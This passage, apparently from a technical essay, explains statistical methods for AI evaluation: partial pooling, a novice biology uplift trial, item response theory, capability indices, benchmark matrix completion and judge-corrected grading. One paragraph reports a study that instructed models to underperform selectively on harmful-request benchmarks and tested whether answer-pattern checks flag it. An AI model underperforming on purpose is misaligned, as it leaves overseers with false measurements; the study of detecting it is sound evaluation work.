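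AISI published a multilevel framework and software package for AI evaluations in 2025, partly because of the cost of evaluations. Solving a single agent task often costs hundreds of dollars in tokens, according to AISI's web summary of the work, *HiBayES*. In the full account, also titled *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) claim stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

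Their first example uses far more data than that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The multilevel model estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). Ordinary 95% intervals for these results are almost identical, since with so much data, pooling hardly changes the separate estimates. Luettgau and colleagues describe the multilevel intervals as much wider than the ordinary standard errors, but a 95% interval always extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

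The multilevel model changes the overall estimate. A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The multilevel estimate is halfway between the two domain scores, and its interval spans both. Averaging the two scores would give the same midpoint, but without an interval that reflects how much the domains differ.

The evidence for small samples comes from GAIA, a 165-task test of general AI assistants. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models about ten times per task, some of them at several levels of reasoning effort. Ten runs are few for any one task, but the whole dataset has 11,650 results, which is plenty for estimating how tasks vary. The example shows that partial pooling can be used when there are many tasks with few runs each. They did not test how often their intervals contain the true value in small samples. With ten runs of a single task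 and no related results, the estimate would depend only on those runs and the prior.

On most GAIA tasks, the models succeeded every time or failed every time. The intraclass correlation is therefore close to 1, and repeated runs provide little evidence about new tasks. A *beta-binomial* model draws a separate success rate from a Beta distribution for each combination of model, task and settings. Because of the all-or-nothing results, it had better estimated predictive accuracy than a binomial model with the same predictors. In the beta-binomial fit, more reasoning effort improved results for OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but for o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

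One of the framework's rules is risky for small samples. Luettgau and colleagues treat two systems as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider. Suppose one system succeeds in 50 of 100 runs, with an interval of about 40% to 60%, and another in 6 of 10, with an interval of about 31% to 83%. They would count as equivalent under the rule, although the second system's true rate could easily be 80%. It is safer to choose the largest difference that would not matter and check whether the interval for the difference between the systems stays within that limit.

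NIST's comparison used more recent models and a non-Bayesian starting point. Keller and colleagues estimated generalized accuracy for 22 models in three ways and got similar estimates. On GPQA-Diamond, the simple average had the widest intervals, an average that uses several runs per question had narrower ones, and the mixed-effects model had the narrowest. NIST says the mixed-effects model is more precise when it is well specified. If its assumptions about how questions vary are wrong, a narrower interval may contain the true value less often. The mixed-effects model also estimates each question's difficulty, which latent-ability models use to predict other scores.

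### The laboratory trial

Pooling influenced the conclusions more in a trial with human participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work related to making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Three of their five tasks formed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, using harmless substitutes for a dangerous virus.

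The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The *risk ratio* (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with language models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. They estimate that, at the low rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

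Because participants completed so few of the tasks, the researchers fitted a multilevel logistic model to all five. It estimated a skill level for each participant and partially pooled the effect of language-model access across tasks.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Micropipetting | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
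| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA quantification | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| Core sequence, from the pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Hypothetical new task, from the pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

For the core sequence, pooling raised the lower limit from 0.24 to 0.69 and reduced the upper limit only slightly. It also moved the estimate from below 1 to above 1. This reversal is not very surprising, because the observed ratio depends on nine people. Two more completions in the language-model group would have raised it to 1.18. The pooled model also uses the results of everyone who finished one or two of the core tasks, and the language-model group did better on two of the three tasks.

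The pooled figure of 1.42 is the statistical model's prediction for a "typical" task of this kind, and its interval includes no effect and some harm. The estimated probability of a ratio above 1 is 85.5%, which is suggestive, but Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing the results. The pooled figure also can't show that language models raise the chance of completing the whole sequence of tasks by 42%, because someone who needs every step to work gets little benefit from help with cell culture if cloning still fails. Only about 18% of the internet group succeeded at cloning, and the language models often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents for it.

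The trial gives little evidence that pooling across tasks was necessary. Hong and colleagues compared four models by a cross-validation score, which measures how well a model predicts results left out of the fit. Allowing for differences in skill between participants improved the score by about 54 points. Adding partial pooling across tasks improved it by only about 2 more, and each score had a standard error of around 16. The main reason to pool is therefore the judgement that the tasks are related. The four models gave broadly similar pooled estimates but differed more on individual tasks.

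Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress by dividing four of the tasks into steps. For 21 of the 22 steps, more people reached the step in the language-model group than in the other group. For each task, the estimated probability that language models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. These results suggest that the models helped people get started, but do not show that they helped people finish.

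### Too few groups

The amount of pooling depends on the estimated variation between groups. Ten past systems were too few to estimate such variation well, and five tasks give an even less precise estimate. On the same assumptions, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed value. More participants would make each task's effect more precise but would not increase the number of tasks. *Ask Which, Not How Good* has the same imbalance. Its error variance is estimated from tens of thousands of independent pieces of information, while the number available for its variance between systems is one fewer than the number of systems.

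When there are few groups, the prior for the spread between them can determine how much their estimates are pooled. In their first example, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that gives a 95% probability to a spread of less than 0.2 on the logit scale, or about 5 percentage points near a success rate of 50%. The coding and reasoning scores differed by 1.8 on that scale, and thousands of answers outweighed the prior. With only 10 questions per domain and a spread of 0.1, each domain's own results would get about 2% of the weight in its estimate.

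A prior that looks vague can have the same effect. Longjohn and colleagues describe a multilevel Beta model in which the two parts of κ, the prior successes and prior failures, each have an exponential prior with a mean of 10,000. They chose this prior to allow a wide range of values, but it gives κ only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being below 100. Suppose a system succeeds in 6, 12 and 18 of 20 runs on three tasks. These results are about 60 times as likely under κ = 5 as under a single common success rate. That ratio is far too small to overcome the prior, so the model would estimate nearly the same rate for all three tasks.

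An evaluator with fewer than about ten groups should repeat the analysis with several priors for the spread between groups and report how much the answer changes. If it changes a lot, the data cannot determine how much to pool, and the separate estimates are more informative than a pooled one.

### Groups that do not belong together

The groups in a partially pooled model should be *exchangeable*, like the past systems behind a prior. They can differ a lot, as long as nobody could have predicted which ones would have high values. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* treats prompt wordings as exchangeable only if they all keep the same task or scoring guide, benchmark content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring mode. A wording that also tells the model to reason for longer belongs to a different setting.

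It is hard to treat the laboratory tasks as exchangeable. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and the language-model group did better at cell culture. More people in that group therefore reached virus production, which could partly explain the group's higher success rate there. If so, the pooled model would count one advantage twice. The tasks also opened at different times, and participants chose which ones to work on. Hong and colleagues say that because of these features, they cannot cleanly separate the effect of language models on any one task from the effects of timing and prerequisites.

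If evaluators know why some groups should be higher, they usually add that reason to the model as a predictor. Partial pooling then applies only to the remaining differences. The GAIA analysis does this with reasoning effort and difficulty level. Adding a weak predictor helps little, however. For example, NIST found that the difficulty ratings from GPQA's question writers were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the 22 models, so adjusting for those ratings would have left most of the variation unexplained.

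### Averages that hide a dangerous subgroup

An average effect can be small while the effect on some people is large. Suppose language models triple the success rate of one novice in twenty and make no difference to the others. If everyone starts with the same success rate, the average risk ratio is only 1.1. A trial with 77 people in the language-model group would include about four who benefit, too few to notice unless the evaluator knew in advance how to recognise them.

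Hong and colleagues could test whether language models helped some novices more than others only on the cell culture task, because the other core tasks had too few successes. They found no significant evidence that the benefit depended on prior biology experience, prior experience with language models, nonverbal reasoning or use of YouTube. But the interval for experience with language models was wide enough to include an odds ratio more than three times as large for people one standard deviation less experienced. The trial therefore doesn't settle whether language models help some novices much more than others.

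Shrinkage can understate how exceptional a group is, just as it can with a system. Suppose a safety test has 20 harmful requests on each of ten topics, and a system complies once on each of nine topics and 10 times on the tenth. Its overall compliance rate is 9.5%, but a user who wants help with the tenth topic gets it half the time. A partially pooled estimate for that topic would be below 50%, and how far below would depend mostly on the nine topics the user doesn't care about. The evaluator can reduce the shrinkage by replacing the normal distribution of topic effects with one that makes extreme values more likely.

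If the evaluator can name a subgroup in advance, it is better to collect more data on it. A trial of misuse by skilled and persistent people should include enough of them for a separate estimate, even if they are rare in the population. The evaluator can still calculate a population average by weighting each group by its true share.

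## Predicting one score from other scores

Some developers now publish results on 40 or more benchmarks with a new model, so an evaluator who can afford only a few runs of an expensive test often has dozens of scores from cheaper tests of the same system. If systems that do well on those benchmarks also tend to do well on the expensive test, the evaluator can predict the system's score before running it and use the prediction as the mean of a prior.

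### Why scores on different tests are related

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Rankings on capability benchmarks agreed closely. Those on knowledge benchmarks agreed about as well with those on reasoning benchmarks as with one another, so a score of either type helps to predict the other. Rankings on safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly, even between two benchmarks meant to measure bias or two meant to measure refusal of harmful requests.

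Agreement between rankings also doesn't prove that a benchmark measures what its name suggests. BBQ is a set of questions about ambiguous social situations, and developers often report its accuracy score as their only measure of bias. Desai and colleagues found that this score ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. So we could predict the BBQ score fairly well from reasoning scores and still learn little about bias.

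How strongly two test scores correlate depends on which models we compare. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), tests correlate when their items cover enough difficulty levels to produce real differences between test-takers. Suppose two tests measure the same ability, each with an independent error of 5 points. If ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models, the correlation between the tests is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8. Among the strongest models, where the standard deviation might be 3 points, the correlation is 9 / (9 + 25), or about 0.26. The error in predicting one score from the other is between 5 and 7 points in both groups, which is small compared with the gap between an old model and a new one but larger than most gaps between leading models.

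### Item response theory

*Item response theory* (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, explains these correlations with a *latent ability*. This is an unobserved number for each system, which we infer from some of its results and use to predict others. The most common version has two parameters for each item, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) credits it to Birnbaum (1968):

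P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that the system passes the item, and θ is the system's ability. The item's *difficulty*, b, is the ability at which the chance of passing is 50%. Its *discrimination*, a, determines how quickly that chance rises as ability increases.

For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 2, a system with θ = 1 has −a(θ − b) = 1.5. Since exp(1.5) is about 4.48, P is 1 / (1 + 4.48), or about 18%. The table shows how P changes with ability and discrimination when b stays at 2.

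| Discrimination, a | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 5% | 50% | 95% |

On the logit scale the formula is a(θ − b). If every item has the same discrimination a, this is the multilevel model for systems and tasks without its interaction term. Letting a vary allows some items to respond strongly to ability and others hardly at all. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the model to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models, and found that discrimination varied by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark.

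Software estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from a table of passes and failures. A new system then needs to attempt only some of the items. Its results give an estimate of θ, which the formula converts into a chance of passing each remaining item. Uncertainty about θ carries over to the prediction. If the inexpensive items put θ between 0.5 and 1.5, the chance of passing the item with a = 1.5 and b = 2 is between 10% and 32%.

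This works only if other systems have already attempted the expensive item, since otherwise there are no results from which to estimate its difficulty and discrimination. (Some methods predict difficulty from an item's text instead.)

### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch's Capabilities Index uses the same curve for whole benchmarks instead of single items, as *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) points out. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Ignoring the score that random guessing would give, the expected score is

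s = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Ho and colleagues fitted this curve to existing scores from about 200 models on about 40 benchmarks. The models were not all tested on the same benchmarks, but the fit can still compare a 2023 model with a 2025 model if a 2024 model shares a benchmark with each. These links are necessary because a benchmark distinguishes models only while their scores are well away from 0% and 100%, and models improve so fast that they soon pass through that range.

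The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling all of them and halving every slope. Two values therefore have to be chosen arbitrarily, and the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, at 150. Twenty points on the index is the gap between those two models, and a model at 150 is not "15% more capable" than one at 130.

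To turn one benchmark score into an estimate of the index, we solve the curve for C:

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

The estimate has a standard error of approximately

σ / (α × s(1 − s))

where σ is the typical distance between actual scores and the curve. A fit made with Epoch's public code gives an example for the private problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, a very hard mathematics test. A score of 50% corresponds to an index of 161.6, with an error of 0.75, and a score of 95% to an index of 176, with an error of 4. These figures imply a slope of about 0.2 and a σ of about 4 percentage points, from which we calculated the other rows.

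| Score | Estimated index | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 154.8 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 161.6 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 168.4 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 176 | 4 |
| 99% | 184 | 19 |

The formula assumes the same σ at every score. In practice, scores scatter less near 0% and 100%, so the last two errors are probably too large. But a nearly perfect score is still weak evidence of how far a model is above the benchmark's difficulty.

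A steep slope makes a benchmark precise over a narrow range. If this benchmark had half the slope and the same σ, the error for a model at 161.6 would double to 1.5, but the error for a model at 176 would fall from 4 to about 2.5.

With several scores, the evaluator can weight each estimate by one divided by its squared error. Combining an estimate with an error of 0.75 and one with an error of 4 gives an error of 0.74, so the saturated benchmark adds almost nothing. This calculation may also understate the true error, because the scatter σ is partly chance but also reflects real strengths and weaknesses that a single number cannot represent. A model that is unusually good at mathematics will be above the curve on every mathematics benchmark, and averaging five of them will not remove that error.

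To predict a system's score on an expensive test from the index, an evaluator needs the test's difficulty and slope, because the index is not a success rate on any task. Estimating these two parameters requires scores from systems that have already taken the test. Scores from two systems are just enough to calculate both parameters, but leave no data for checking the curve.

### Four skills instead of one

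A single scale cannot describe test-takers with opposite strengths. Most people solve nearly all the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many AI models do the reverse. A Bayesian extension of the index in 2026, which includes groups of humans as test-takers, therefore gives each test-taker four abilities. The expected score on a benchmark is

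s = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

where g is the score from guessing, d is the difficulty, and a₁ to a₄ are the benchmark's *loadings*, which say how much each skill counts. The four skills that emerged were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests.

The extension had only 6% of the possible scores, or about six for the average test-taker. Many combinations of abilities and loadings fit so little data equally well, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the software found two different sets of skills. The researchers needed two ordering priors to make the runs agree:

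- A strict ordering of human groups. For example, a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every skill, and a committee is at least as good as any of its members.
- A mild expectation that each release in a model family improves on the one before, with larger gains over longer gaps. The data can override it.

With only the human-ordering prior, there were still two solutions. With both priors, all ten runs found the same four skills, and the extension predicted left-out scores much better than a one-skill version. But the runs differed in where they placed the human groups. In six runs, the best AI models were probably above the average human on abstract puzzles, while in the other four they were below.

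Recent models also have estimates for the question-answering skill, although no leading model had scores on the eight benchmarks that define it most clearly. Those estimates come mainly from the priors, so an evaluator should check which scores support an ability estimate before using it.

### Completing a table of scores

*Matrix completion* treats score prediction as filling the gaps in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most methods assume that the table has *low rank*, meaning that a few numbers per model and a few per benchmark are enough to reproduce it. In a table of rank 1, each cell is the model's number multiplied by the benchmark's number. With rank 2, each cell is the sum of two such products.

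Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They had 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of the table. Their method, BenchPress, predicts the rest in five steps:

1. Convert each percentage score to a logit.
2. For each benchmark, subtract the mean of the known logits and divide by their standard deviation.
3. Give each model an offset equal to the average of its standardized scores.
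4. Find two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark whose products best reproduce what the offsets leave unexplained.
5. Add the offset and the two products for each empty cell, then reverse steps 2 and 1 to get a percentage.

Step 4 uses *alternating least squares*. The software starts with random numbers for the models and benchmarks. It holds the benchmark numbers fixed while it finds the best model numbers, then does the reverse, and repeats. A penalty on large numbers shrinks the correction for models and benchmarks with few scores. BenchPress averages the results from ten random starts.

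Suppose a benchmark's logits have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a model's offset is 0.6. If the model's two numbers are 0.5 and −0.8 and the benchmark's are 0.4 and 0.5, the correction is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2. The standardized prediction is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the logit is 0.2 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.8. This gives a predicted score of 69%, compared with 75% without the correction.

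Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose rank 2 because it gave the lowest error on hidden scores. It remained best on the logit scale when they removed the 17 newest models from the fit and predicted each one's scores separately. They also report that two factors explain more than 90% of the variance in parts of the table with no missing scores. That evidence is weaker because these parts are small. One has 10 benchmarks but only 7 models, another has 42 models but only 4 benchmarks, and having so few rows or columns limits the number of possible factors.

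The main factor is general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks increase with it. The other factor separates long-context and coding tests from tests of web-search agents and competition mathematics, and does not rank stronger models above weaker ones.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress by hiding known scores and predicting them. They report median errors, so half of the individual errors were larger. The errors are in percentage points for most benchmarks.

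| What BenchPress knew about the target model | Median error |
|---|---|
| A random half of its scores | 4.6 |
| Scores on five benchmarks chosen for accuracy | 3.93 |
| Scores on five chosen low-cost benchmarks | 4.55 |
| One score, with all other data from earlier models | 9.20 |
| Five scores, with all other data from earlier models | 4.83 |
| Ten scores, with all other data from earlier models | 2.57 |

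The 3.93 figure is based on five benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, Codeforces and ARC-AGI-1. The first three test knowledge and reasoning, and Codeforces is a programming-contest rating. Zeng and Papailiopoulos selected the five using the same table they used to measure the error, so the error would probably be larger on new data.

The last three rows cover 27 models and are closer to how an evaluator would use the method, since each prediction relies only on models released before the target. But in every row except the top one, the scores BenchPress was given count as predictions with zero error. For a model with 25 known scores, revealing ten puts ten zeros among the 25 errors, so the median is only the third-smallest of the 15 real errors. Much of the apparent improvement from 4.83 to 2.57 could come from this way of counting. With five revealed scores the effect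 is smaller, but the typical error on the hidden scores is still above 4.83.

Some decisions depend only on which model scores higher. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, BenchPress ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. Across all pairs without ties, the rate was 83.8%.

A language model can make similar predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models and asked it to predict the target's score. Its median error was 4.70 points without the names of the models and benchmarks, and 3.50 points with them. The names may have helped by letting GPT-5.5 infer what the benchmarks require or recall published results, but only the inference would help with a test that nobody has run.

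### How far to trust a predicted score

We can use a predicted score as a prior once we know its typical error. If errors were normally distributed, a median absolute error of 4.6 points would correspond to a standard deviation of about 6.8 points. For a predicted success rate of 60%, the concentration formula gives κ = 0.24 / 0.068² − 1, or about 50 trials. With 14 successes in 20 runs, the combined estimate would be 63%. If the standard deviation were 15 points, κ would be only about 10, and the estimate would be 67%.

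The larger error is more realistic for an expensive test. Some of BenchPress's errors are very large, and its average error per model varies about fortyfold. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions were better for benchmarks that many models had taken, and for those whose scores closely followed another benchmark's. They were also better for models that had many known scores or were similar to others in the table. Removing all benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, made no clear difference. Expensive tests usually lack the traits that improve prediction. The table includes only benchmarks with scores from at least eight models, and few tests with human participants or week-long runs would have that many.

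BenchPress also estimates the reliability of each prediction. A small additional model, trained on hidden scores, predicts the size of the error from the factors that affect reliability and from how much several prediction methods disagree. The median error was 1.83 points for the 20% of predictions rated most reliable, 2.51 for the top 40% and 3.10 for the top 60%, compared with about 4.6 for all predictions. An evaluator could skip the benchmarks with the most reliable predictions and spend the savings on the others.

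BenchPress uses the same estimates to calculate a 90% prediction interval and the probability that a prediction is trustworthy. The interval uses *conformal prediction*, which sets its width from errors on known scores instead of assuming that errors are normally distributed. A common version divides each of those errors by its predicted size. If 90% of the ratios are below 2.5, the interval for a new prediction extends 2.5 times its predicted error on either side. A predicted score of 60% with a predicted error of 4 points would get an interval of 50% to 70%.

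Conformal intervals have the stated coverage on average, for new scores that resemble the ones used to set the intervals' width. For example, if four in five scores come from popular benchmarks, intervals with 90% average coverage could contain 95% of the scores on popular benchmarks but only 70% of those on rare ones. An evaluator using a rare benchmark therefore can't rely on the 90% figure.

### Missing scores and mixed settings

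Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* that standard matrix completion assumes the gaps in the table are random. Public scores violate this assumption because popular models are more likely to have results on popular benchmarks, and developers can leave out disappointing results.

Suppose true scores on a test vary around the values expected from other scores, with a standard deviation of 7 points, and developers publish only the scores above those values. The published scores would then average 5.6 points above the expected values, and the unpublished ones 5.6 points below. A method fitted to the published scores would overestimate the unpublished ones by about 11 points. Testing the method by hiding published scores and predicting them, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos did, would not reveal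 this error.

Saha and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial tables, some of which had gaps that depended on the missing values. One comparison tested it against an established method on four sets of language-model results. The network predicted better on two, including BenchPress data, and worse on the other two. This comparison also used known scores, so it does not show that the network can correct for selective publication. We think the best check is to run some of the missing tests. If an evaluator runs six chosen at random, each on a different model, and all six scores are lower than predicted, the predictions are probably too high, because this would happen only about 1 time in 64 with unbiased predictions.

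The scores also come from different settings. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs can change a score by 1 to 3 points, that different test software can change it by more than 5, and that developers' own figures may be optimistic. They reply that a rough prediction is enough for deciding whether to run a benchmark, and that insisting on one setting would leave too few scores. This is reasonable for that decision, but BenchPress therefore predicts the score that would probably be reported publicly, not the score a system would get under specified conditions. Predicting the latter would take a smaller table of results, all from similar settings.

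Similar test formats can also make scores agree. Desai and colleagues related the correlation between benchmarks to both purpose and format, and found that sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a purpose. The formats were multiple choice, free answers with an exact key, and free answers graded by a language model. Expensive tests often have a format of their own, such as a laboratory session or a week of agent work, so correlations among inexpensive tests with similar formats may overstate how well any of them would predict an expensive one.

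### Few models and many items

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) question whether methods developed for human exams suit AI data. They point out that AI benchmarks have fewer test-takers and far more items, and that models' abilities may be skewed or clustered.

Item parameter estimates are unstable when they are based on few models. If every model above some ability passes an item and every model below it fails, the fit keeps improving as the discrimination parameter grows, so the estimate never converges. An item that separates 50 models perfectly by chance may therefore look far more informative than it is. The problem is worse when many of the models are related, because ten versions of one model provide less information than ten unrelated models.

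Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the instability by splitting their models into two halves, choosing the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and estimating the same items again in the other. The items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on the safety benchmark AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors that made extreme parameter values unlikely raised these figures to 68% and 76%. So IRT can work with fewer than 200 models, but it still overestimates the discrimination of the top items, even with suitable priors. Estimates for an expensive test with results from only ten models would depend much more on the priors.

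There is also disagreement about what ability means. *Position* (2025) points out that two systems with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates under the two-parameter model, because passing an item with high discrimination counts for more. This weighting is useful if discrimination reflects the skill we care about. If the evaluator wants to know the share of tasks a system completes, they should convert the ability estimate into an expected success rate on those tasks before reporting it.

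The fitted model can help identify systems that it does not describe. It gives a probability for every pattern of answers, so a system that fails easy items and passes hard ones stands out even if its total score is normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by instructing models to be extremely cautious on only some of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The check flagged at least 80% of these altered runs, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. A flag is a good reason not to use a system's ability estimate to predict its other results.

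### Dangerous skills that general scores miss

A factor that explains 90% of the variance in scores can still fail to capture an important skill. Suppose past models' scores on a test of dangerous biology have a standard deviation of 20 points, and general capability explains 90% of the variance. The standard deviation left unexplained among those models is 20 × √0.1, or about 6 points. But if a developer trains a new model on specialized laboratory data, the prediction from its general scores may be 30% when its true success rate is 70%, and fitting the general scores more closely would not reveal the error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress cannot reliably predict the scores of a model whose pattern of strengths has no close match in the table. Predictions can also fail when a new model is stronger than all earlier ones.

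Adding more factors helps only if the table contains tests of the relevant skill. For safety, one factor is too few. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained 47% of the variance in models' abilities on the eight safety benchmarks, while three explained 77%. The three were strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. Truthfulness was almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so in a single "safety score", the same tendency to refuse would raise a model's result on one benchmark and lower it on another.

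Adding skills together, as the four-skill version of Epoch's index does, can also be wrong for dangerous tasks, because it lets a strong skill make up for a weak one. Suppose a task depends equally on planning and laboratory knowledge, with both loadings equal to 1 and a difficulty of zero. For a system with abilities of 3 and −3, the sum is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. If the task instead requires success at both parts separately, the chance is 95% × 5%, or about 5%. For attacks with many necessary steps, adding skills may therefore overestimate a system with one serious weakness and underestimate the effect of removing that weakness. A form in which a benchmark requires every skill at once was also tried, but the software could not find a stable solution.

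A few direct runs are the best protection against these errors because they can reveal a conflict with the predicted rate. If the true success rate were the 30% predicted from the general scores, 8 or more successes in 10 runs would happen only about 1 time in 630.

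## Cheap automatic grades corrected by a few trusted ones

Sometimes running the system is cheap but grading its answers is expensive. An evaluator can collect 5,000 written answers overnight but may only be able to pay experts to grade 100 of them. Another language model, acting as a *judge*, can grade all 5,000. Its grades are a proxy and may be too generous or too harsh on average. If the experts grade a random sample of the same answers, the evaluator can measure the judge's average error and subtract it.

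### The difference estimator

Suppose the judge passes 80% of the 5,000 answers. People grade 100 of them, chosen at random, with these results:

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 68 | 10 |
| Judge fails | 2 | 20 |

The judge passes 78 of these 100 answers and people pass 70, so the judge's pass rate is 8 points too high. Subtracting 8 points from 80% gives an estimate of 72%.

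*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the general form of this correction. Let f be the judge's grade and y the human grade, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With N answers graded by the judge and n graded by both,

estimate = (mean of f on all N answers) + (mean of y − f on the n double-graded answers)

On average, the first term equals the judge's pass rate and the second equals the true pass rate minus the judge's. Their sum is therefore correct on average, however biased the judge is. This holds only if the double-graded answers are a random sample and the human grades are right. (If evaluators choose what to label in light of earlier results, they need to weight each label by one divided by its chance of selection, as Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human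 Feedback*, do.)

The variance of the estimate is

Var(f) / N + Var(y − f) / n

This treats the two terms as independent. They overlap slightly when the 100 answers are among the 5,000, but the effect here is negligible.

In the example, Var(f) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and dividing by 5,000 gives 0.00003. The difference y − f is −1 for 10 answers, +1 for 2 and 0 for the other 88. Its variance is 0.12 − 0.08², or 0.1136, and dividing by 100 gives 0.00114. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these two results, about 3.4 percentage points. The 100 human grades alone give an estimate of 70% with a standard error of 4.6 points. Without the judge, the evaluator would need about 180 human grades to reach 3.4 points, or about 1.8 times as many.

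Nearly all the remaining error comes from the double-graded answers. Having the judge grade another 50,000 answers would barely improve the estimate.

The correction can also fail badly in small samples. If the judge and human graders both grade only 20 answers, there is about an 8% chance that they agree on all of them. The evaluator would then make no correction and report 80% with a standard error of 0.6 points, even though that score is 8 points too high.

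### Limiting the harm from a poor judge

PPI helps only if y − f varies less than y does. If the judge and the human graders pass the same share of answers, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between their grades. Below that, PPI's estimate is noisier than one from the human grades alone.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic solved this problem in *PPI++* (2023) by giving the judge's grades a weight λ:

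estimate = λ × (mean of f on all N) + (mean of y − λf on the n double-graded answers)

A weight of 0 uses only the human grades, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. The estimate is correct on average for any weight fixed in advance. *Power tuning* means choosing the weight that minimizes the variance:

λ = Cov(y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

With this weight, the variance is

(Var(y) / n) × (1 − ρ² × N / (N + n))

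where ρ is the correlation between the human and automatic grades. In the example, the covariance is 0.68 − 0.78 × 0.70 = 0.134, so λ is about 0.77. The tuned estimate is 71.5%, with a standard error of 3.3 points, and the 100 labels are worth about 195.

For pass/fail grades, a simple weighted average gives almost the same result. People passed 87% of the answers that the judge passed and 9% of those it failed. The judge passed 80% of all answers and failed 20%, so weighting the two rates by these shares gives an estimated pass rate of 71.6%.

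The next table shows what 100 human labels are worth when the judge grades a very large number of answers and passes the same share of them as human graders do.

| Correlation, ρ | Ordinary PPI | With power tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 71 labels | 110 labels |
| 0.5 | 100 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 167 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 526 |

An automatic grader's rate of agreement with people can look much better than its correlation with them. The automatic grader in *GDPval* agreed with human experts on 66% of comparisons. If the grader and the experts had each preferred the AI system's work half the time, with no ties, that agreement would correspond to a correlation of 0.32, which would save only about 10% of the human labels.

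### Evidence from machine translation

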